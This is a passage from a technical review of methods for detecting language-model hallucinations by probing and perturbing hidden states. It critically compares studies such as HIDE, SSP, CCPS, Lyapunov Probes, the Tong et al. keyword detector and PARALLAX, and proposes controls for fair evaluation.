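For n tokens, the standard unbiased formula has terms such as n − 3 in its denominators, so it needs at least four tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues replace these terms with n so that they can score shorter answers too. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias and prove that the bias disappears as n grows, but HIDE uses at most about 20 tokens.

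The bias can dominate the score. If γ is very small, all the similarities are close to 1, whatever the states contain. With four tokens, the three terms in the brackets are then 12, 9 and −18, which add up to 3, so the score is 3/16 = 0.1875. For n tokens, the score is (n − 1)/n². The standard formula gives exactly 0 here, which is correct because identical similarities are no evidence of dependence.

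All six examples that the paper gives for Llama-3-8B match (n − 1)/n² almost exactly:

| Answer | Tokens used | (n − 1)/n² | HIDE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert as an actor | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
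| A sentence about who cannot commit civil disobedience | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

In these examples, the score measures little except the number of tokens. The tokens for Ross Bagdasarian include words such as "album", so the model evidently wrote more than his name. HIDE flags this answer as a hallucination at the suggested threshold of 0.12, although the answer is correct, because the reference answer, David Seville, was Bagdasarian's stage name.

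Other results in the paper fit this explanation. HIDE's AUROC hardly varied across the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B or the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, as expected if the score does not depend on what the states contain. It also stayed about the same for values of γ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, but fell sharply when γ was 0.1 or more, where the similarities are no longer all close to 1. With the standard biased estimator, which centres the similarities, the scores never exceeded 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

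HIDE nevertheless averaged an AUROC of 69 to 74 across four datasets for each of six models, and the paper reports an average improvement of about 29% over the best other method that needs only one answer. Length alone might explain much of this. Long answers are more likely to ramble, and the labelling also penalises them. One labelling rule requires a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. In one of the table's examples, the question is who played Solomon in *Little House on the Prairie*, and the reference answer is "Todd Bridges". A correct 14-word sentence containing that name would include both of the reference's words, but they would be only 2 of its own 14, giving a usual ROUGE-L score of 0.25. The rule would therefore label the sentence a hallucination, and HIDE would tend to flag it too because it is long. Comparing HIDE with a detector that only counts tokens would show how much the hidden states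 contribute.

HIDE also handles very short answers badly because it always gives a one-token answer a score of 0. It therefore flags the correct answer "Greece" to a question about *Captain Corelli's Mandolin*. On TriviaQA, where many answers are this short, HIDE had an AUROC of 65.65 with Llama-3-8B, while a method that compares the hidden states of several answers had 81.06. Hallucinations may still be decoupled from the input, but these results are weak evidence for that.

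### Keywords that support different answers

Removing a single keyword from the question gives more direct evidence of what an answer depends on and shows which answer each keyword favours. Tong and colleagues explain their keyword experiment in terms of latent keys, which are associations that a model may use to retrieve an answer. In their example, the phrase "Warner Bros. Records" may activate a key that leads to Eric Clapton, while the condition about the All-Stars should activate one that leads to Rod Stewart.

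If each key reliably leads to its own answer, the answer depends on which key has more weight. Under two further assumptions about the rest of the prompt and the training data, the odds of the right answer are proportional to

[π(k_r)/π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r)/P(x | k_w)]

Here k_r and k_w are the right and wrong keys, π is how common a key was in the training data, and P(x | k) is how strongly the question's words x go with that key. Suppose the wrong key was three times as common as the right one, but the question's words fit the right key twice as well. If the odds of a right answer equal the product of these two ratios, they are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so the model answers correctly 40% of the time. It can make a mistake even when it has stored the relevant fact.

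The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA, whose questions ask the model to choose between two scientists. It used only questions for which a separate test had shown that the model had learned the relevant facts. Removing a keyword had an average effect of 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for correct ones. The researchers averaged the signed changes in the margin and dropped the sign only at the end, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, effects of +1 and −0.8 would average 0.1. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.388 to 0.524 for wrong answers and 0.443 to 0.560 for correct ones, also overlap considerably. The data therefore do not clearly show that removing a keyword affects correct answers more. The keywords do matter, however, since replacing a nearby span without a keyword had an effect of only 0.037 for wrong answers and practically zero for correct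 ones.

The link between a person and a keyword was also about equally strong in both groups, so a strong link can support a wrong answer as well as a right one. In descriptions of the scientist whose profile contained the keyword, the model mentioned the keyword in 41% of texts for questions it had answered wrongly and 39% for those it had answered correctly. In descriptions of the other scientist, the figures were only 8% and 7%, respectively.

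To test whether frequency in training causes such preferences, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each on sentences about them. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. At the lowest dose, two of these linked the person to one institution and two to another. At the highest dose, 28 sentences linked one person in the pair to the first institution and two to the second, and these counts were reversed for the other person. The models then had to choose between the two people in questions where the institution fitted both equally well. From the lowest dose to the highest, the preference for the person more often linked to the institution grew from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3. The trend was positive in all nine runs, though the effect in Llama was small. The experiment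 adds causal evidence that familiarity contributes to these preferences, at least for facts that a model learns in later training.

Keywords in the question competed more often when the answer was wrong. For 449 wrong answers and 611 correct ones, the researchers removed every possible combination of up to six cues in the question, including words such as "not". They counted two cues as competing if they changed the margin in opposite directions, each by more than 0.10. In wrong answers, 19.3% of pairs competed, compared with 13.7% in correct ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points). The difference persisted at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20. Most pairs did not compete in either group, so competition alone would make a weak detector of wrong answers.

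A follow-up experiment tested whether the direction of these effects predicts what the model writes. It used 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly and that contained two strong cues with opposite effects. The researchers removed one or both cues and sampled ten new answers each time. As a control, they removed random spans of the same length.

| Cue removed | Right answers | Right answers with random spans removed |
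|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| The one supporting the wrong answer | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| The one supporting the right answer | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

Removing a strong cue improved or worsened the answers, depending on which candidate the cue supported. Removing both cues made the answers worse than leaving the question unchanged. The researchers chose these questions for their strong opposing cues, so the percentages do not measure how often removing a keyword would help in general. The model gave the right answer more than a third of the time without any intervention, which means many of its errors were unstable.

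Two of the paper's examples show why direction matters more than distance. In one, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" moved the margin by 1.00, and the model then preferred Hawking by 0.33. In the other, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63. Removing a phrase about the Canada Gairdner award moved the margin further, by 1.62, but still left Yamanaka ahead by 0.01.

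### A detector that removes keywords in two stages

The detector that Tong and colleagues built on this idea looks at what happens after the strongest cue is gone. It compares the model's answer with an alternative and works in two stages:

1. It divides the question into two-word spans, neutralises each in turn as in the keyword experiment, and records how the margin between the two answers changes.
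2. It deletes the span with the largest effect from the text and repeats the test on the remaining spans.

The remaining cues should have strong effects if the deletion has let the right key take over from a wrong one, and weaker effects if it has left the model uncertain about a correct answer. A logistic regression learns to distinguish the two patterns using 127 features. Forty-seven describe changes in the scores, and the rest come from hidden states. Some of those states are unperturbed, so the results do not measure perturbation alone. However, the full detector outperforms a matched version without the perturbation features.

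With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910 on the ScientistQA questions for which the model had learned the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the whole dataset. On the first set, the AUROC was 0.822 for Mistral-7B and 0.861 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers trained the detector on ScientistQA and applied it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, the AUROC was 0.931 for Llama and about 0.85 for the other two models. A fact-checking model with access to the scientists' profiles did better on both ScientistQA sets, with 0.926 and 0.987, but a detector would rarely have such profiles in practice.

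The choice of alternative helps the detector somewhat. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, one of the two candidates is always correct, so whenever the model is wrong, the alternative is right. Ordinary users don't have a pair of answers that is guaranteed to include the correct one. For the reading-comprehension test DROP and the mathematics test GSM8K, another language model writes the alternative and may sometimes supply the correct answer from its own training.

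The paper therefore also tests a version with no alternative, which tracks only changes in the probability of the model's own answer. For Llama, this version's AUROC was 0.866 on the ScientistQA questions with known facts, 0.896 on TriviaQA and 0.873 on DROP, between 0.036 and 0.069 lower than with an alternative. For Qwen on DROP, the AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.728. On GSM8K, removing the alternative slightly helped two of the three models. Much of the signal therefore remains without an alternative, but the loss can be large. This fits the idea that knowing where the model's preference goes after a disturbance helps.

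The latent-key account explains some of the results across datasets better than others. Tong and colleagues sort errors into four groups:

- In a knowledge deficit, the model does not know the answer.
- In wrong knowledge, it has learned something false.
- In context distraction, it knows the answer but a competing cue wins.
- In unstable inference, small changes in sampling or intermediate steps change the answer.

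Their detector should do best on context distraction errors. These make up 57% of errors on the ScientistQA questions with known facts and 35% on the full dataset, and the detector is weaker on the full dataset. On TriviaQA, however, context distraction accounts for only 11% of errors and wrong knowledge for 48%, yet the detector's AUROC is 0.949, its highest for Llama. On GSM8K, context distraction accounts for 47% of errors, but the AUROC is only 0.747. The researchers suggest that mathematical errors are spread over many steps and do not depend on one keyword. The definitions of the error groups also differ somewhat between datasets, so the shares are only roughly comparable. Even so, the TriviaQA result suggests that the detector picks up more than competition between keys.

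### What remains of the conflict over direction

Separating displacement from answer stability removes the apparent contradiction between SSP and CCPS. Truthful answers could have larger displacements in the middle layers and still need a larger perturbation at the last layer to change. They could also move further towards the boundary, as long as they started far enough from it. For example, an answer whose margin falls from 6 to 4 stays the same, while one whose margin falls from 1 to -0.5 changes.

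Whether real models behave this way is still unknown, because none of these studies compares the raw displacements of true and false answers. Researchers could test this by splitting each shift at a middle layer into a part along the gradient of the final margin and a part perpendicular to it. If SSP and CCPS are both right, the hidden states of truthful answers should move more overall, but the answers should lose a smaller fraction of their margin. Tong and colleagues already compute hidden-state shifts at layer 16 for the spans with the largest effects, so their data could provide a first test.

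Familiar falsehoods can have margins as large as those of true answers, so the separation does not help with them. Removing a misleading keyword can reveal the right answer only if the model has learned it. The researchers classified nearly half of the TriviaQA errors as cases where the model had learned something false.

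## Whether perturbing adds anything to reading the state as it is

The main studies of perturbation all compare their methods with a probe of the unperturbed state, but most also change several other things. A method may therefore beat the probe because it uses a larger network or extra inputs rather than because of the perturbation.

### The comparisons side by side

The table compares each method with an unperturbed probe from the same paper. The results come from Luo and colleagues for SSP, Luan and colleagues for Lyapunov Probes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues for CCPS, and Tong and colleagues for the keyword detector. All values are percentages. The Lyapunov rows show the area under the precision-recall curve and the other rows show AUROC, so gains are only roughly comparable between methods.

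| Method, model and test | Unperturbed probe | With perturbation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP, Llama-3-8B, average of four datasets | 71.66 | 75.38 | +3.72 |
| SSP, Qwen2.5-7B, average of four datasets | 67.98 | 72.72 | +4.74 |
| Lyapunov Probes, Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.82 | 86.46 | +7.64 |
| Lyapunov Probes, Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 79.26 | 80.00 | +0.74 |
| Lyapunov Probes, Qwen-3-4B, PopQA | 64.41 | 64.02 | −0.39 |
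| CCPS, four models, MMLU multiple choice | mostly near 50 | 77.1 to 83.3 | large |
| Keyword changes, Llama-3.1-8B, ScientistQA | 89.4 | 91.0 | +1.6 |
| Keyword changes, Llama-3.1-8B, new subjects | 85.4 | 89.6 | +4.2 |

The three Lyapunov rows show the largest gain, a small gain and the only loss among 16 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain is 5.5 points on TriviaQA, 2.0 on PopQA, 1.5 on CoQA and 0.3 on MMLU, or 2.3 points overall. Luan and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2% over standard probes, but their table gives only about 3%, even in relative terms. In eight further comparisons on two vision-language models, the average gain is 2.0 points.

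### Larger networks, extra layers and different inputs

Besides adding a noise sentence, SSP trains a prompt generator and a three-layer encoder, which can find patterns that a linear probe misses. In the ablations with Llama-3-8B, the version without the encoder averaged almost six points less than the linear probe, and the versions with a static prompt and with prompt tuning scored slightly lower than the probe. SSP beat the linear probe only when it had an encoder and could adapt the noise to each answer. A fairer baseline would train the same encoder on the unperturbed state alone, using the same 100 labelled answers.

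Lyapunov Probes add perturbed data, a separate training stage and a transformer that combines three layers of the language model. Ablations on TriviaQA help separate the effects of these changes. Across the four models, the full method beats the standard probe by 5.5 points on average. Without perturbed data, the lead is still 4.4 points, so about four-fifths of the gain doesn't depend on perturbation. Llama-3-8B accounts for nearly all of the remaining 1.1 points. When the method uses one layer instead of three, its lead shrinks to 1.3 points, even with perturbed data.

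The comparison in the CCPS paper has a different problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained three versions of SAPLMA on different layers, and a score near chance is unusually low for such a probe. Luan and colleagues got 79.26 on MMLU from an ordinary probe of Llama-3-8B, compared with 57.48 from sequence probability, but they trained and tested on the same dataset. The CCPS study trained on other question sets and tested on MMLU, so SAPLMA may have learned features of the training questions that didn't carry over. The study also searched for a good network design for CCPS, and it gave every method the same learning rate and weight decay, which may not have suited them all.

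CCPS also has the advantage that many of its features are computed directly from the logits, whereas SAPLMA has to learn from the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. A better control would be to train the CCPS classifier on only the twelve features measured before any perturbation, and then add the features that measure the response to it.

### Adding keyword changes to the same states

The keyword study comes closest to isolating the effect of perturbation. Tong and colleagues first give a classifier the unperturbed hidden states for the model's answer and for a competing one. They then add the changes in those states when influential keywords are neutralised. The type of classifier and the training and test questions stay the same.

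A separate ablation uses only the changes. The table combines the two sets of AUROC values. "New subjects" are the athletes, musicians and buildings in the transfer test.

| Model and test | Unperturbed states | Changes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ScientistQA | 0.894 | 0.783 | 0.910 |
| Mistral-7B, ScientistQA | 0.807 | 0.679 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScientistQA | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.853 |
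| Llama-3.1-8B, new subjects | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.896 |
| Mistral-7B, new subjects | 0.695 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new subjects | 0.627 | 0.831 | 0.829 |

On ScientistQA, the changes caused by perturbation do worse alone than the unperturbed states. Adding them to the unperturbed states improves the score by less than two points for Llama and Mistral and by 9.1 points for Qwen. The average gain across the three models is 4.2 points, although the paper reports it as 9.1 in its table and 3.5 in its text. On new subjects, the average gain is 12.7 points, and the changes alone do at least as well as the unperturbed states for every model.

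The changes may transfer better because subtraction removes the part of the hidden state that depends on the topic. Suppose one number in the state is 5 for questions about scientists and 9 for questions about athletes, and removing a keyword lowers it by 1 if the answer is correct and by 2 if it is wrong. A classifier trained on the raw number for scientists would fail on athletes, but one trained on the change would work for both. If this is the reason, other differences between hidden states for the same question might also transfer well. Subtracting the state for the competing answer from the state for the chosen one would test this without any perturbation.

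The two versions are still not perfectly matched. The one with perturbation has more inputs, and the method weights each change by its effect on the preference between the two answers, so some of the gain may come from how the output responds. The detector also uses both the direction and the size of each change. The result does not show whether truthful answers have larger displacements.

Perturbing random parts of the question is less useful than perturbing the parts that influence the answer. When Tong and colleagues neutralised random spans in both training and testing, the changes alone had an AUROC on new subjects of 0.784 for Llama, 0.601 for Mistral and 0.633 for Qwen, all well below the results for selected keywords.

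Another of their controls does not isolate the effect of perturbation. For Llama on ScientistQA, a detector that used only the original margin between the answers had an AUROC of 0.653, while the full detector had 0.908. They take the difference as evidence for the value of perturbation, but the full detector also reads unperturbed hidden states, which reach 0.894 on their own in the table.

The keyword detector does not always beat a simpler probe. On GSM8K with Llama, a probe of an unperturbed middle layer scored 0.806 and the keyword detector scored 0.747. Under a different training and testing procedure, the probe's lead narrowed, with scores of 0.750 and 0.736.

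### Transfer to other datasets

Transfer tests can show whether a detector has learned something about truth or only about one dataset. When Luo and colleagues trained detectors on TriviaQA and tested them on TydiQA-GP, SSP scored 73.89 and the linear probe 67.06. The 6.8-point gap is larger than either average gain in the first table. With Llama-3-8B, SSP scored 73.98 after training on TydiQA-GP itself, so changing the training dataset seems to have barely lowered its score. However, plain self-evaluation, which needs no training, scored higher than SSP did with either training set. The encoder may also transfer better than a linear probe for reasons unrelated to the noise.

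Luan and colleagues report results for Lyapunov Probes transferred to new datasets, but not for standard probes transferred the same way. Standard probes trained on the target datasets outperformed the transferred Lyapunov Probes in all eight cases, though they had the advantage of labels from those datasets.

The keyword study has a larger but less closely matched transfer test. Tong and colleagues trained several detectors on Llama's answers about scientists and tested them on 849 questions about the new subjects. The keyword detector had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.677 for the middle-layer probe and 0.606 for SAPLMA. Perturbation probably explains only part of this gap, because the unperturbed states in the closely matched comparison gave an AUROC of 0.854 on a similar set of 477 questions. Those states came from two layers and included the competing answer, which neither of the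 simpler probes used.

Performance fell further when the type of question changed. The same researchers trained the keyword detector on TriviaQA and tested it on DROP, whose questions require reading a passage. The AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.709 for Llama, from 0.964 to 0.852 for Mistral and from 0.910 to 0.705 for Qwen. They did not report this test for a probe of the unperturbed state.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

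A carefully matched comparison can still mislead if the test data contain a shortcut. In *PARALLAX*, a May 2026 preprint, Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such shortcuts with 22 detection methods, six datasets and 12 models. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on the other models.

In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, a setup the researchers call teacher forcing. They class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live generation, meaning that a model wrote the response freely and someone labelled it afterwards. RAGTruth tests whether a response agrees with the documents supplied to the model, so its labels measure faithfulness to a source more than knowledge of facts.

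To detect shortcuts, they built a baseline called TxtEmb that compares only the words of the hallucinated and reference answers. It uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection, and then computes cosine similarity. They flag a detector if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. They also resample the test data to estimate uncertainty and shuffle the labels to check that the score falls to chance.

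The next table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT and SAPLMA both read hidden states without perturbing them. DRIFT is the researchers' own probe, unrelated to the detector of the same name by Bhatnagar and colleagues. It subtracts hidden states at four depths from one another and passes the resulting 49,164 numbers to a logistic regression. SAPLMA, in this study, is a simpler logistic regression on one layer.

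| Dataset | Answers in prompt | TxtEmb | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Perturbation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | No | | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from HaluEval, where DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with the model's own answers. Two other methods that depend on paired answers reached 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, and the researchers attribute these scores to the prompts too.

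TxtEmb is harder to interpret because it uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have in practice. The paper's formula also gives the same score for the true and false answers to a question, so the researchers must have computed the scores some other way. A classifier that takes only the response as input would be a better control, because it could exploit only shortcuts that a detector could also use.

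The methods that performed well were mainly supervised probes. Across all 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged an AUROC of 0.879 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.669 and SAPLMA 0.706. A version of DRIFT that joined the states instead of subtracting them did slightly better than either, averaging 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA. Most methods that need no labels were close to chance on most datasets, and even the supervised probes failed on RAGTruth.

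HaluBench has shortcuts too. The researchers describe TxtEmb as being at chance on live-generation datasets, but it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their table. DRIFT still leads it there by 0.14, well above their threshold. On TruthfulQA the lead is only 0.04, so by their own rule they should have flagged that dataset. HaluBench also covers several domains, and a probe could score higher by recognising domains where false answers are common.

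DRIFT transferred poorly between most datasets. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, but one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 there, which means its predictions tended to be backwards. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector transferred much better, though between sets of factual questions with similar labels. The difference suggests that a supervised probe may learn what counts as an error in the kind of dataset it was trained on.

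Conclusions about individual methods are tentative because the paper's text and main table disagree. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table also includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The 0.78 is the score of a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers.

The same probe scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to popular myths being confident errors with little variation, which would fit the view that stability follows familiarity. But a logistic regression trained on labels should have learned that low variation goes with false answers here, and scored above 0.5. The reversal may have occurred because TruthfulQA pairs a true and a false answer for each question. If the sampled answers depend only on the question, both members of a pair have the same features, so a probe trained on one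 would tend to mislabel the other.

### A perturbation of the answer itself

Unlike SSP and CCPS, one of the 22 methods perturbs the response itself by swapping a name, altering a number, reversing a negation or making what the researchers call a boundary violation. A small network learns from the difference between the average hidden states of the original and altered responses. The network needs no truth labels because the researchers know which version they altered.

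Most of these edits can change whether the answer is true. Replacing Campbell-Bannerman with Asquith turns a correct answer about Balfour's successor into a false one. If the original answer was false, the same kind of edit may only replace it with another false answer. The probe therefore learns to distinguish an answer from a corrupted copy, which does not show whether the state behind the original answer is stable under perturbation.

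Combining all four kinds of edit gave an AUROC of 0.571 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.529 to 0.543 for each kind alone. This was the only label-free method the researchers singled out as exceeding chance there, although they also state that no method did so significantly. A score unrelated to the labels would fall between about 0.445 and 0.555 in 95% of tests on all 500 RAGTruth responses, or between about 0.38 and 0.62 on only the fifth set aside for testing. The 0.571 result is therefore weak evidence, especially since it was the best of many attempts.

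The result for TruthfulQA is also unclear, because the paper reports two different scores for the probe. The score is 0.710 in an ablation, close to SAPLMA's 0.751, but 0.54 in both overall tables. Label-free perturbation would be competitive with a supervised probe if 0.710 is correct, but barely above chance if 0.54 is.

The shortcut in HaluEval does not directly apply to the main perturbation studies. Luo and colleagues also use TruthfulQA, but they run their detector on answers the model wrote, without the reference answer in the prompt. ScientistQA includes both candidates but doesn't mark the correct one. Detectors could still rely on other patterns in these data, such as the typical wording or length of correct answers.

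### Controls for a sound test

A convincing test would start with an unperturbed detector that has the same layers, network size and training data as the perturbation method. It would also account for four other explanations:

- Answer length can predict truth without any help from the hidden states. If 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones are short, a score based only on length has an AUROC of 0.80. Comparing answers of equal length removes this advantage.
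- Perplexity should be similar for true and false answers, given the effect of unfamiliar wording that Haller and colleagues found. The same applies to the questions and any inserted noise sentences.
- Unperturbed confidence may already predict how an answer responds. Researchers can compare answers with the same P(True) or logit margin. The need for this control varies between datasets. On HaluBench, average log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.56, so it could not explain the much higher scores of the probes.
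- Label quality affects both training and testing. HaluBench uses an automatic judge, whose habits a supervised probe might learn along with the truth. Human graders should therefore label at least the test answers, without seeing the detectors' scores.

Researchers could apply the first three controls together by training a classifier on length, perplexity, confidence and the unperturbed detector's score. They would then add the response to perturbation as an input and measure the improvement on held-out answers. Comparing the results with those from a random disturbance of the same size would show whether the choice of perturbation matters.

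The training and test sets must also be properly separate. ScientistQA has several questions about each scientist, so Tong and colleagues normally put all questions about one person in the same set. When they divided the questions at random, the AUROC of the middle-layer probe rose from 0.730 to 0.904 for Llama, although another of their tables gives 0.765 instead of 0.730. The keyword detector gained less than one point. A random split could have hidden most of the detector's advantage over the probe. In other datasets, the same mistake could favour the perturbation method.

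### Models and access

The main comparisons cover only models with published weights:

| Study | Language models |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Luan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-4B, Falcon-7B |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B |
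| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters |

The last study reports results from its perturbation probe only for Llama-3.3-70B, and its models ran with weights compressed to four bits. The other perturbation results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models respond in the same way.

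All these detectors read hidden states, so users cannot run them on a commercial service that returns only text. Tong and colleagues suggest a version for such services that would delete keywords, ask the question again and compare the new answers with the answers given after control edits. They expect it to give a coarser signal and have not tested it.

The keyword method also takes much more computation than an ordinary probe. In the exact version, the model scored about 76 sequences per question, which took 2.65 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Using attention to select the most promising words reduced this to 1.68 seconds, with little loss of accuracy for Llama but a larger loss for the other two models on new subjects. The extra computation is easier to justify on unfamiliar subjects, where the changes helped most, than on ScientistQA, where two of the three models gained less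 than two points.
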